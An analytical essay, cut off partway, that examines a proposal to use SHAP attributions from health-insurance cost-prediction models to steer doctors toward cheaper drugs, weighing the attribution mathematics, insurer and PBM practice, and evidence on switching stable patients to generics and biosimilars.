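# Using Cost-Prediction Models to Steer Doctors Toward Cheaper Drugs

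## The proposal and the argument behind it

A cost-prediction model uses records of past care to estimate how much a person's or group's care will cost over a future period. Health insurers in the United States use such models to set premiums. In 2020 a team of data scientists and engineers at Lumiata, a Californian analytics company, suggested that insurers could also use them to find which drugs raise a patient's predicted cost, and then ask the prescribing doctor to consider a cheaper drug that works about as well. The team called this a "win-win opportunity" because the insurer would spend less and the patient, paying less at the pharmacy, would be more likely to keep taking the medicine.

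The suggestion takes up a few sentences near the end of a paper about pricing employer health plans. About 150 million Americans have health insurance through an employer, and the insurer must quote each employer group a price when its contract is up for renewal. The insurer may lose the customer if the quote is too high and loses money if it is too low. In *Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans*, Kshirsagar, Hsu and colleagues (2020) wanted to find the groups that would cost less than 95% of what the insurer's model predicted, because the insurer could offer those groups a 5% reduction and still make a profit.

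A large insurer, called "Delphi" in the paper, supplied claims (the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies submit) for 14 million members from 2015 to 2017. Lumiata used them to build two models. One estimated each member's monthly cost from about 4,000 inputs, including age, sex, past spending, diagnoses, procedures and counts of prescriptions for particular drugs. The other averaged these estimates across an employer group and adjusted the result for factors such as the group's recent growth and its share of very expensive members.

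The insurer held back 648 employer groups with 349,715 members for the test. It hid the last four months before each group's renewal and the year that followed, and Lumiata had one chance to submit its predictions. Lumiata's average error was 0.192 of the average monthly cost per member, about 20% lower than the 0.239 for the insurer's model. Its model also identified 84% of the groups that could have had a reduction, although roughly a third of the groups it flagged could not. The comparison is imperfect because Lumiata predicted the full price of care while the insurer's model predicted only the insurer's own payments, so the two companies had to rescale their figures. The test years also overlapped with the training years, and new drugs and prices might have made the model less accurate later.

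Even so, this is good evidence for a pricing tool but much weaker evidence for a tool that singles out one patient's drugs. The groups had about 540 members on average, so the errors in individual predictions partly cancel. The authors report accuracy only for groups, whereas the drug suggestion would run on the member-level model.

The suggestion appears in a passage on transparency. Actuaries must show regulators how they arrived at certain rates, and underwriters must explain prices to customers, which is hard to do with thousands of inputs. The team therefore applied SHAP, a method that uses a rule from game theory to split one prediction into dollar amounts per month, one for each input. These amounts are called attributions. A cost driver is an input with a large positive attribution, whether or not it causes the cost.

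Kshirsagar and colleagues first propose using the attributions to adjust for price changes. If glipizide, a diabetes drug, were to become 20% cheaper next year, the insurer could multiply the glipizide attributions of every member on the drug by 0.80 and quote a lower rate. They then propose using the attributions to help patients take their medicines. Drug prices are rising, more people have high-deductible plans, and patients who pay more take less of their medicine. The insurer could therefore use the attributions to find the drugs that raise projected cost, and suggest to the doctor an alternative "with similar efficacy". The team did not test this proposal. They sent no suggestions to doctors and did not measure changes in adherence, which means how far patients take their medicines as prescribed. The idea does not appear again in the paper's discussion or conclusion.

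They thank their investors, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Venture Fund and Khosla Ventures. The two had led an $11 million funding round for Lumiata, as Pennic reported in *Lumiata Raises $11 Million to Accelerate AI Powered Health Analytics* (2018). The Blue Cross fund invests in young companies that are strategically relevant to the Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, according to a company notice that the news site Santelog reprinted. This does not make the proposal wrong, but the people who called it "win-win" sold software to insurers and were partly funded by them. In 2022, the kidney-care company Somatus bought strategic assets from Lumiata to predict which patients would become expensive or sicker, as Healthcare Innovation reported in *Kidney Care Provider Somatus Acquires Lumiata* (2022).

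### Who handles a prescription and who pays for it

Who could benefit depends on how Americans pay for drugs. The doctor chooses the drug and the patient takes the prescription to a pharmacy. The pharmacy sends a claim, usually to a pharmacy benefit manager (PBM), a company that runs drug coverage for an insurer or employer. The PBM works out what the patient owes, pays the pharmacy and charges the insurer. It also draws up the list of covered drugs (the formulary) and negotiates rebates, which drug makers pay back after the sale, often in return for a good place on the list.

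PBMs process about 90% of drug claims, according to MACPAC's *Pharmacy Benefit Managers and Medicaid* (2026), a brief by the commission that advises Congress on public insurance for people with low incomes. Three of them, OptumRx, Express Scripts and CVS Caremark, managed 79% of claims in 2023, according to KFF's *What to Know About Pharmacy Benefit Managers (PBMs)* (2025), a brief by a health policy research organisation. UnitedHealth Group, which has its own insurance business, owns OptumRx; the insurer Cigna owns Express Scripts; and CVS Health owns both CVS Caremark and the insurer Aetna. "The insurer" in Lumiata's proposal is therefore often part of a corporation that also earns money from handling the drugs.

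The federal government's *Glossary of Health Coverage and Medical Terms* defines several ways patients pay part of the bill. A deductible is the amount the patient pays, usually each year, before the plan begins to pay. A copayment is a fixed sum, such as $15 for each purchase. Coinsurance is a percentage, such as 20%, of the allowed amount. The glossary defines the allowed amount as the most the plan will pay for a service. Kshirsagar and colleagues use the term for the full price the plan recognises, which is the insurer's payment plus the member's share, and that sense is more useful here. The out-of-pocket cost is what the patient pays through deductibles, copayments or coinsurance.

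In the glossary's worked example, Jane's plan has a $1,500 deductible, 20% coinsurance and a $5,000 yearly limit on what she pays herself. A doctor's visit with an allowed amount of $125 costs her $125 before she meets the deductible, $25 afterward, and nothing once she reaches the limit. A $125 drug under the same rules would cost her the same amounts. Lumiata's model predicts $125 in every case, so the insurer cannot tell from its output alone what Jane would save with a cheaper drug.

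### The six premises

Spelled out in full, the win-win argument needs more steps than Lumiata's team wrote down:

1. Attributions from a cost-prediction model find the drugs whose replacement would lower cost.
2. For such a drug there is a cheaper one that works as well for this patient.
3. The saving, or a worthwhile part of it, reaches the patient.
4. Patients who pay less take more of their medicine and are healthier for it.
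5. Doctors who receive a prompt will switch the right patients.
6. An insurer may use patients' records, and its influence over doctors, in this way.

If all six hold, steering doctors toward cheaper drugs saves the insurer money, helps patients and wrongs nobody. The paper states the second and the fourth more or less openly. It cites one source, a 2019 study of what patients pay for neurological drugs, for the claim that higher out-of-pocket costs reduce adherence. It assumes, in the phrase "through increased affordability", that the saving reaches the patient. It does not discuss whether doctors would act on the suggestion, or whether an insurer ought to make it.

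The insurer's gain and the patient's gain depend on different premises, which is the main weakness in calling the arrangement a win-win. An insurer can spend less on drugs even if the cheaper drug suits the patient worse, at least until the consequences lead to hospital bills. It can also save when the patient's copayment stays the same. In that case, the patient has no lower price to improve adherence and bears any risk of switching drugs without getting anything in return. A programme could thus look successful in the insurer's accounts even if two or three of the premises about patients were false.

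The argument does not have to work for every drug, though. The second premise is easy to defend when a generic, a copy with the same active ingredient, replaces a brand-name drug, and a patient who has not yet met the deductible gets the lower price immediately. A defender of the proposal could restrict it to cases like this. The prediction model would then be less useful, because most such cases can be identified from a list of brand-name drugs that have generics. Unlike the others, the sixth premise concerns what an insurer is entitled to do, so figures for savings or adherence cannot settle it.

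### What insurers and PBMs do now

Insurers and PBMs already predict individual members' drug costs and write to doctors about cheaper drugs. It is harder to establish whether anyone combines the two in the way Lumiata proposed.

The closest documented case is Prime Therapeutics, a PBM that launched HighTouchRx, a programme in which pharmacists contact prescribers (Prime Therapeutics, 2022). At the time, 19 Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans or their affiliates collectively owned the company. In 2025 a new rule capped out-of-pocket drug costs at $2,000 a year for patients in Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. The cap leaves drug plans with more of the expense. That April, the conference poster *Medicare Member Drug Cost Predictive Model* (Prime Therapeutics, 2025) described a model trained on 2.5 million Medicare members. The model predicts each member's drug costs for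 the next twelve months and flags people whose spending is likely to double and pass $2,000. A monthly report covers more than a million members, and the company's researchers say pharmacists may use it to "optimize drug therapy".

That is close to Lumiata's idea, but the key difference is that the poster ranks the model's inputs by their importance over all members, with the number of prescribers and recent spending near the top. A pharmacist can learn from the report which members will probably be expensive, but not which drug accounts for the prediction. Prime Therapeutics lists a breakdown by drug as a possible future improvement. The model also leaves out rebates. In an interview, *How the Medicare Member Drug Cost Predictive Model can forecast* (Cook, 2025), the Prime researcher Nick Friedlander mentions "explainable predictions" but does not say what form the explanations take.

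The poster also reports accuracy for single patients, which Lumiata's paper does not. The version that uses mainly pharmacy claims had a root-mean-square error, a measure that weighs large misses heavily, of $10,963. Assuming that each person would spend the same as last year gave an error of $11,743. The model's error is about 7% lower, but it is still more than three times the $3,210 that the average member had spent in the previous year. A few very expensive patients account for much of this kind of error, but those are the patients the insurer most wants to find.

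There is an evaluation of HighTouchRx, but it does not test attributions. The program uses more than 2,500 clinical rules to pick cases, such as patients who take two drugs that do the same job. In *Validation of Long-Term Savings From a Pharmacist-to-Prescriber Telephonic Intervention*, a poster from October, Prime Therapeutics (2025) followed 938 cases from 2021 and 2022 for up to two years each and counted $31.3 million in savings. All 938 were successes, meaning that the doctor had agreed and the claims showed a change, so the total cannot show how often doctors refuse. The researchers also had no comparison group and did not assess adherence.

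Of the cases, 404 involved duplicate therapy. Another 282 concerned how the pharmacy dispensed a drug, as when a patient moved from one 280-milligram tablet of the cancer drug ibrutinib to cheaper 140-milligram capsules at the same daily dose. Only 36 were brand-to-generic switches, and 2 were in the category "lower cost alternative", which sounds most like Lumiata's proposal. The programme promises that the patient's share of the cost will not rise, a more modest aim than lowering it.

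Prime's marketing puts more weight on the technology. Prime Therapeutics' *Helping to lower drug costs* says that the company and Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama "apply machine learning" to claims to find inappropriate use, and that pharmacists then contact the prescribers. The page doesn't explain what the machine learning adds to the rules. The study on prescriber outreach in Prime Therapeutics' *AMCP 2026 research posters* (2026) covers a single drug interaction.

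Other insurers send written cost prompts, messages that name a cheaper option for a particular patient. EmblemHealth began faxing them to the prescribers of its Medicare members in August 2025, but its announcement, *Lowering Medication Costs for Our Medicare Members* (2025), doesn't explain how it finds the cases. Ambetter Health published a sample of its form in *Lower Drug Costs for Your Patients Are on the Way* (2024). In the sample, Ambetter asks the doctor to stop the next refill of Vyvanse, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and to tick a box for generic Ritalin or generic Adderall. Each option is rated by how much it saves, with "High" meaning more than 75% and "Med" meaning 25% to 75%. Neither option has the same active ingredient as Vyvanse, so the switch would change the patient's treatment, not just the brand.

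RazorMetrics, the company that runs the Ambetter service, says in *Navigating High Drug Costs* that its platform uses artificial intelligence and machine learning to lower drug spending, but again gives no details. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the company's tool offers doctors alternatives from a cheaper level of the formulary but does not display the price the patient will pay. Doctors therefore cannot tell from the prompt how much of the saving would reach the patient. Alerts that fetch the patient's price from the PBM while the doctor is prescribing, like the one described by CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, do not use prediction.

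There is no known public evaluation of a programme that chooses drugs by their attributions in a cost model, though insurers may run such programmes without publishing the results. For now, evidence for or against Lumiata's version has to come from studies of its separate premises.

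## What a cost attribution shows

The first premise of the win-win argument is that a cost-prediction model's attributions show which drugs could be replaced to lower cost. Testing this premise requires understanding how the software calculates attributions, which takes a little game theory.

### How the Shapley value divides a prediction

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. What a player adds depends on who is already on the team. Shapley's rule therefore has the players join one at a time, records what each adds on joining, and averages that amount over every possible order of joining. For player i among n players:

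φ(i) = average over all n! orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of players who joined before i, and v(S) is what they earn without i. The shares always add up to the total payoff. A player who never adds anything gets nothing, and two players who always add the same amount get equal shares.

The SHAP software treats a model's inputs as the players and a single prediction as the payoff. This gives the additive formula that Lumiata used:

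prediction = average prediction + sum of all attributions

In the member-level model, the sum includes 3,996 inputs. Kshirsagar and colleagues report that 500 or fewer often accounted for 95% of a group's predicted cost, although those inputs differed between groups.

The following example is invented. A model has two inputs, heart failure and a brand-name drug called B. It predicts $200 a month for a patient with neither, $700 for heart failure alone, $500 for B alone and $900 for both. To explain the $900 against the $200 baseline, the calculation adds the inputs in each order:

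| Order | B adds | Heart failure adds |
|---|---|---|
| B first | $300 | $400 |
| Heart failure first | $200 | $500 |
| Average | $250 | $450 |

The attribution assigns $250 of the predicted $900 to drug B and $450 to heart failure, and the remaining $200 is the baseline. If B costs $180 a month and its generic costs $20, switching the patient to the generic saves $160. An insurer that mistook the attribution for the saving would expect $250, but even stopping B without replacing it would save only $180.

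### Why the saving differs from the attribution

A drug helps to predict cost because the drug itself costs money and because the people who take it tend to be ill in a particular way. Claims contain little information about how severe an illness is, so a prescription is often the best sign of severity that a model has. Of the $90 gap in the example, $20 is the price of the generic, which the insurer would still have to pay. The other $70 is the cost of the doctor visits, tests and hospital stays typical of patients who take B, and it remains when they switch drugs.

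For this reason a very cheap drug can look like a cost driver. The clearest evidence comes from a Swiss study, *Prediction of health care expenditure increase* (Jödicke, Zellweger and colleagues, 2019), which used claims for 373,264 adults to predict whether each person's total health costs would rise or fall from 2014 to 2015. Swiss claims contain no diagnoses, so the researchers relied heavily on prescriptions, sorted into 449 drug classes. Their best model was right 67.6% of the time, while predicting a rise for everyone would have been right 51.9% of the time.

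Costs rose for 58.1% of patients who had not been in hospital in 2014, compared with 63.1% of those who took folic acid, a cheap vitamin, and 61.4% of those who took sulfonylureas, older diabetes tablets such as glipizide. Folic acid was most informative in a group of 634 people under 35 who had few prescriptions and few doctor visits in the spring. Costs rose for 88% of them, 23 percentage points more than for similar people selected without regard to folic acid. The likely explanation is pregnancy, and a cheaper vitamin would not reduce the cost of a birth.

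Some drugs predicted a fall in costs instead. Costs fell for about 70% of the patients outside hospital who had received opioid anaesthetics, because their operations were already over. The researchers call changes in cost unsuitable for judging which drugs cause them. Their study is only indirect evidence about Lumiata's model, since they predicted the direction of change and did not use SHAP. Lumiata also had diagnoses, which should provide some of the information that came from drugs in the Swiss data. But both teams trained boosted decision trees (models that add up many small sets of yes-or-no rules) on claims.

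A low attribution can also hide savings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a drug costs $500 a month and prevents $450 a month in hospital care. A model that captured both effects perfectly would give the drug an attribution of about $50, so it would rank low among cost drivers. If an equally effective copy costs $100, an insurer that overlooks the drug for this reason misses a saving of $400 a month.

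The $50 in this case correctly measures what taking the drug adds to the total, compared with taking nothing. The insurer, however, wants to compare the drug with its substitute. If the two work equally well, they save the same amount on hospital care and differ only in price. So even a perfect estimate of a drug's effect on total cost would be the wrong number for choosing which drugs to replace.

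### What the model knows about drugs

The pharmacy claims that Lumiata received listed a product code and a cost for every drug, but the member-level model has no input for what a member spent on a particular drug. According to the table of inputs in Kshirsagar and colleagues, the model represents drugs mainly as counts of codes. It has 230 inputs from a coding system used in the paper to group products by molecule, 31 from a second system that also groups drugs, and a few summaries such as the number of different codes. Spending is a separate set of 28 inputs, which are totals for different periods and care settings.

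This matters most for generics. A brand-name drug and its generic contain the same molecule, so if the grouping works as described, both add to the same count. The model would then give the same attribution to a patient on the $180 version and a patient on the $20 version, other things being equal. The attributions therefore appear to be no help in finding brand-to-generic switches, which are the easiest kind to defend.

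The attributions also can't isolate the cost of rare drugs, because the team kept only inputs present for at least about one member in a thousand. A drug that fewer people take has no count of its own, however expensive it is, so its cost can show up only in broader inputs.

The model can also attribute the cost of a common drug to past spending. The authors call cost inputs the "most powerful" predictors of future cost. A member who has taken a $180-a-month drug for a year has $2,160 of past spending from that drug. The model can use the yearly total to predict that this spending will continue, without using the drug count. The attribution then goes to "total cost in the last year", which doesn't tell a pharmacist which drug to ask the doctor about.

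### The glipizide example

The proposal to multiply glipizide attributions by 0.80 after a 20% price cut has the same problem. It would scale "Glipizide-related pharmacy costs", but the model has no such input. An insurer would have to scale the attribution for the glipizide count, and that attribution reflects everything that tends to go with taking glipizide.

Suppose this attribution is $40 a month, because the tablets mark a person with diabetes who will need blood tests and eye examinations, and the tablets themselves cost $4. The 20% price cut saves $0.80, but the rule takes $8 off the projected cost. In a group of 540 people with 20 on glipizide, the rule would lower the projection by about 30 cents per member per month instead of 3 cents. That difference hardly matters to a premium, but an insurer would apply the rule to many drugs. The rule could also take off too little. If a $200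 drug has an attribution of only $30 because past spending has absorbed most of its price, a 20% price cut saves $40 but the rule takes off $6. The attribution alone doesn't show whether the rule takes off too much or too little.

The rule is nearly correct for a model that adds up each drug's price. In such a linear model, a drug's attribution is its price multiplied by the difference between the member's use and average use. If one member in ten takes a $4 drug, the attribution for someone who takes it is $4 × (1 − 0.1), or $3.60. A 20% cut then removes $0.72 instead of $0.80, because the other 8 cents are part of the average prediction. Lumiata chose boosted trees over linear regression because the trees performed better.

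### Which average to use

The example of heart failure and drug B compared the patient with one reference patient who had neither. SHAP normally compares a person with an average over many people, and the analyst must choose where to get values for the inputs that each step leaves out. For a conditional average, the values come from people who match the patient on the inputs already included. For a marginal average, they come from the whole population, even if the resulting combination makes no sense.

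Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, showed how much this choice can change an attribution. In their example, the model's output equals its first input. The second input always has the same value as the first, but the model doesn't use it. The conditional average gives the second input half the credit, while the marginal average gives it none.

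Suppose that one member in ten has heart failure, that everyone with heart failure takes the same $4 tablet, and that nobody else takes it. The model uses only the diagnosis. It predicts $700 with heart failure and $200 without, so the average is $250. For a patient with heart failure, whose prediction is $450 above that average, the conditional average assigns $225 to the diagnosis and $225 to the tablet. The marginal average assigns all $450 to the diagnosis.

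Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal average is the right one, but only for explaining how the inputs cause the model's output. They state that they are not discussing causes in the world outside the computer. The tablet and the diagnosis always occur together, so a model that used the tablet instead of the diagnosis would predict equally well. The marginal average would then assign the whole $450 to the tablet, which would describe the model accurately but be useless as a guide to saving money.

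In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), SHAP's creators, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, and their colleagues argued that the right average depends on the use. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and changed each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average value, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the inputs with marginal rather than conditional averages. In another test, they used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Ranking with conditional averages recovered more of the 40. Both rankings did better than a random order.

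Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) were less willing to leave the choice to the user. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, they called it a "catch-22". Conditional averages give credit to inputs that the model ignores. Marginal averages require running the model on combinations of inputs that were absent from its training data, such as a patient who takes insulin but has no record of diabetes, and its predictions for such patients may be very inaccurate.

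They also showed that duplicate inputs change the result. Suppose the heart failure model gains a third input, a count for B's drug class, which is present exactly when B is. The predictions stay the same. With conditional averages, however, B's attribution drops from $250 to about $133, its duplicate gets another $133, and heart failure drops from $450 to about $433. Lumiata's model has many overlapping inputs like this because it counts the same prescriptions under several coding systems and time windows. If an insurer sorted drugs by attribution, adding a duplicate input could move B down the list.

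*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the inputs are closely correlated. This applies to claims data, where prescriptions, diagnoses and past costs are closely correlated. The paper's results also indicate that switching from marginal to conditional averages does not help. The ranking becomes stable only if the inputs differ enough in their effects.

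### What happens if the input changes

Kumar and colleagues also objected that a large attribution does not show what the model would predict if the input changed, as it does when a patient switches drugs. If the insurer deletes B from the record of the patient with heart failure, the prediction falls by $200, from $900 to $700. The attribution is $250 because it averages this $200 with the $300 that B adds for somebody without heart failure, even though this patient has it.

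*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) extends the objection to every method, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the prediction and which treats each input separately when the model does. It proves that, for sufficiently flexible models, such attributions need not be better than random guessing at answering certain questions about the model, such as whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction, or whether a small change in the input would affect the prediction at all. The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways near the patient but have the same attribution.

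Their experiments gave similar results. They trained neural networks on five data tables and three sets of images, and SHAP performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler methods, which measure only how the prediction changes near the case in question, sometimes did much better on the tables.

The theorem only partly fits Lumiata's model. It requires inputs that can take many values, and some of Lumiata's are yes-or-no. It also requires a kind of model that boosted trees match only approximately. Most importantly, it concerns the worst case, so it cannot show that a particular attribution is wrong. It does mean that an insurer has no general guarantee and would have to check. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model again with the input changed. For one drug and one patient, this takes a single extra run and gives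 the $200. This number is only the model's forecast for a patient whose record lacks B. It still includes what B indicates about illness, so it is not the $160 saving.

Other critics object to Shapley scores even as a description of the model. *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in a computing journal, gives examples of small decision trees in which irrelevant inputs outrank the one that decides the prediction. Its examples average uniformly over all possible cases, which is simpler than anything in real claims. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) examines one case in a similar tree with three inputs. The first input's value alone fixes the prediction, yet its score is exactly 0 because its positive and negative contributions cancel. The other two inputs, which cannot change the prediction while the first stays the same,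 score 0.08 and −0.5. The paper proposes "corrected" scores, which depend on whether a set of inputs is enough to fix the prediction. These may rank inputs better, but they no longer split a predicted cost into dollars, the feature that attracted Lumiata.

### Attempts to make attributions causal

The SHAP project warns against using attributions to decide what to change. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Lundberg and four co-authors simulate a company that wants customers to renew a subscription. Their model predicts renewal well. In its attributions, customers who report more bugs appear more likely to renew, and customers with bigger discounts appear less likely to. This doesn't justify adding bugs or withdrawing discounts, because customers who need the product use it more and so report more bugs, and sales staff give the largest discounts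 to customers who seem likely to leave. In the simulation, discounts increase renewals slightly.

Doctors prescribe much as these sales staff give discounts, keeping the stronger drugs for patients who are doing badly. A cost model will therefore tend to associate strong drugs with high costs, even where the drugs reduce costs. Dillon and colleagues say an input's attribution can be read causally when the input is independent of the other inputs and of any factors not in the data, but that this is uncommon unless the data include some experiments.

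They also describe a remedy, double machine learning, for cases in which the data include everything that influences both the input and the outcome. An analyst studying a drug would use one model to predict who takes it from diagnoses, age and other background, and another to predict cost from the same information. The analyst would then check whether the unexplained part of drug use is correlated with the unexplained part of cost. In the simulation, this method correctly found no evidence that advertising, which the attributions had rated highly, had any effect on renewals. The requirement that the data include every shared influence is hard to meet with claims, because doctors choose drugs partly because of symptoms and conversations that never appear on a bill.

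Several recent papers try to build causal knowledge into attributions. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood sugar test. Both diabetes and breakfast raise the reading. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes, because the breakfast already explains the high reading. Someone who took this as advice would recommend eating more carbohydrates. The paper's method simulates setting the other inputs to chosen values instead of observing them, and breakfast then gets no importance. The method needs a diagram of what causes what and assumes that no hidden cause is missing from it, but nobody has such a diagram for 4,000 inputs drawn from claims.

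*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the diagram from the data and weights each attribution by the estimated causal effect. This avoids drawing the diagram by hand, but the weights are only as good as the learned diagram. Other work suggests that the field is far from settled. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) finds a fault in each of the earlier causal versions it compares and offers a new method. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example in which a causal form of SHAP wrongly ranks one person's credit above gender and produces no defined value for a second person. A survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), lists the link between attribution and causation as the clearest open problem and calls the dispute over averages still "live".

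Reliable causal attributions would help an insurer find out whether a drug keeps people out of hospital. They would help less with Lumiata's suggestion, because they still compare taking a drug with not taking it, rather than with taking a cheaper one.

### What attributions add to a price list

The win-win argument can work without this form of its first premise, because the insurer can calculate the savings from its own claims. Each pharmacy claim shows which drug the patient received and its allowed amount. The insurer can look up the cheaper options and subtract their cost, which gives $160 for the patient on B without any model. Claims leave out rebates, so the result can overstate what the insurer would save, but attributions have the same defect because they come from the same claims.

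The best argument for attributions is that they can help an insurer decide where to look. An insurer may have millions of members but only enough pharmacists to call a few thousand doctors, and price lists will produce far more possible switches than they can pursue. The gene experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some support for this use, since ranking genes by attribution found more of the relevant ones than chance would. But that was a simulation with a simple additive response, and a biologist would go on to test the candidates in a laboratory. An insurer would likewise have to check each candidate drug's price and substitutes, and could then rank the candidates by the saving instead of by attribution.

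Unlike a price list, attributions contain personal context. The same $180 drug might have an attribution of $190 for one patient and $600 for another. The additional $410 reflects what the drug, combined with the rest of the record, indicates about the second patient. Lumiata's proposal would put this patient at the top of the list. It might be wiser instead to treat an attribution far above the price as a warning that the patient is seriously ill and that changing the drug needs particular care. This is speculation, but it uses the attribution for what it measures.

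Attributions might also suggest questions for research. If patients on one of two similarly priced drugs consistently have higher attributions than patients on the other, despite similar diagnoses, an insurer would have a reason to commission a proper comparison of the drugs to find out why.

To be worth using, attributions would have to find better drug switches than a comparison of prices does. An insurer could test this cheaply. For the same members, it could draw up one list of possible switches by attribution and another by price difference, give both to pharmacists who do not know which is which, and count the workable switches and the dollars saved. Kshirsagar and colleagues report no such comparison.

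## When a cheaper drug is equivalent

The second premise of the win-win argument is that each expensive drug has a cheaper alternative that works as well for the patient. An accurate list of possible savings would not establish this. Lumiata's team asked for an alternative "with similar efficacy" but did not define that phrase. In practice, a "lower cost alternative" can be anything from the same tablets sent by post to a drug that works differently in the body.

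| Swap | What changes | What regulators require | What can still differ for one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same drug from another pharmacy, or in a 90-day supply | Where and how often the patient collects it | No new evidence | Late deliveries; wasted tablets if the dose changes |
| Generic | The maker, the inactive ingredients and often the look | Evidence that about the same amount of active ingredient reaches the blood | The effect of small dose differences, for a few drugs; confusion over a new pill |
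| Biosimilar, a close copy of a drug made in living cells | The maker and the production process | High similarity and no clinically meaningful difference from the original | Immune reactions; a fear of the new product |
| Another drug in the same class | The active ingredient, and sometimes the device | Approval of each drug for its own uses, but no proof that one can replace the other | Response, dose, side effects and interactions |
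| A drug from another class | How the treatment works | The same as for a drug in the same class | All of these, plus any benefit the old drug had for a second condition |

Ambetter's sample form proposes two replacements for Vyvanse, one of each of the last two kinds. Generic Adderall is an amphetamine, like Vyvanse, while generic Ritalin contains a different stimulant, methylphenidate.

### Starting a drug and changing one

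Two drugs that are equally effective on average may not be equally effective for a patient who is already doing well on one of them. Suppose drugs A and B each help 70 of every 100 patients. Of the 100, 55 would do well on either drug, 15 only on A, 15 only on B and 15 on neither. In a trial, the drugs would look equally effective, and an insurer could reasonably ask doctors to start new patients on B if it is cheaper. But if all 70 patients doing well on A were switched to B, 15 of them, or about one in five, would lose an effective treatment.

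The problem is worse if doctors try the cheaper drug first, as insurers often require. All 100 patients then start on B, 30 fail and move to A, and 15 of those do well. B has already failed for every patient who is stable on A, so a prompt to switch back to B would be wrong each time, even though the drugs are still equivalent on average.

A generic largely avoids this problem because it has the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug, so nearly everyone who does well on the brand-name drug should do well on the generic. More people may respond to only one of two drugs when the drugs are less alike.

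Non-medical switching means changing a stable patient's drug for reasons of cost or coverage, and its effects are hard to judge from studies that include patients who switched for medical reasons. In *Clinical and economic ramifications of switching antipsychotics in the treatment of schizophrenia*, about a third of patients changed drugs within a year, and their care cost about $3,000 a year more than the other patients' care. But patients usually change antipsychotics because the old one is failing, so the extra cost does not show that switching caused harm. Changes that a payer imposes on everyone are better evidence, because they happen for reasons of price and not because a patient is getting worse.

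Doctors are wary of such switches. In the survey *Physicians' perspectives regarding non-medical switching of prescription medications*, about 46% believed their patients had lost some benefit, and about half thought patients took less of their medicine afterwards. Only 13% said the switches often led to more hospital stays. These are impressions, and doctors are more likely to hear from patients who do badly.

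### Generics and the look of the pill

*Switching Stable Kidney Transplant Recipients to a Generic Tacrolimus* explains that regulators normally approve a generic based on a test in healthy volunteers, who take one dose of each product at different times while researchers measure the drug in their blood. The usual American rule is that the 90% confidence interval for the ratio between the two products must lie between 80% and 125%. Because the whole interval has to fit inside those limits, a generic that delivers 20% less on average would fail, and the average difference is normally much smaller.

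Patients do not seem to stop taking an ordinary drug because a generic replaces the brand. *Adherence to changing from brand-name to generic atorvastatin in newly treated patients* used insurance claims to follow people on a common cholesterol drug. After 180 days, 75.6% of those who changed to the generic were still taking it, compared with 67.3% of those who stayed on the brand. The difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for earlier adherence and illness (hazard ratio 0.97), but the confidence interval (0.61 to 1.55) was too wide to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

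A Spanish study, *Treatment persistence and adherence and their consequences on patient outcomes*, found that patients who started on a generic statin took less of it than patients who started on a brand, and had higher cholesterol and more heart attacks and strokes. The researchers mention packaging and tablet form as possible reasons. Generics and brands cost the same in Spain, so these patients had no lower price to encourage them to keep taking the generic. The study was not randomized, and doctors may have chosen brands for people who were more careful about their health.

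Pharmacies can also change a pill's colour or shape by buying from a different generic maker. In 2014 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published a study of 11,513 Americans who had started generic heart drugs after a heart attack. They compared refills that came just before a patient stopped with refills of patients who carried on. The odds of stopping were 34% higher after a change of colour and 66% higher after a change of shape. Refill records cannot prove that the new look caused patients to stop, but unfamiliar tablets give them an obvious reason to hesitate. Any change of supplier carries this risk, so switching from one generic to a slightly cheaper one may not be worth the saving.

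Switching from a brand-name drug to its generic is the best-supported swap, but few of these swaps are left to make. *Comparative Effectiveness of Generic vs Brand-Name Levothyroxine in Achieving Normal Thyrotropin Levels* reports that when both versions exist, Americans get the generic about 97% of the time. An insurer that wants large savings from prompts therefore soon has to propose other kinds of changes.

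### Biosimilars

Manufacturers make biological drugs, such as the arthritis treatment infliximab, in living cells, so a copy, called a biosimilar, is never identical to the original. In the United States, a doctor must prescribe a biosimilar by name unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has declared it "interchangeable", in which case a pharmacist may substitute it like a generic. The FDA has typically asked for extra studies of patients switching between the original and the biosimilar before declaring it interchangeable. The European regulator treats biosimilars as interchangeable once it approves them, according to *Biosimilars of anti-VEGF agents in retinal diseases*.

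The evidence for switching stable patients is better for biosimilars than for any other expensive group of drugs. *Safety outcomes when switching between biosimilars and reference biologics* (Herndon, Ausin and colleagues, 2023) pooled 31 studies of 21 biosimilars, all randomised trials or extensions of them, in which 5,252 patients switched from an original to its copy or the reverse. The differences between patients who switched and those who didn't in deaths, serious adverse events and stopping treatment because of side effects all rounded to zero. For serious adverse events, the confidence interval ran from one percentage point fewer to one more.

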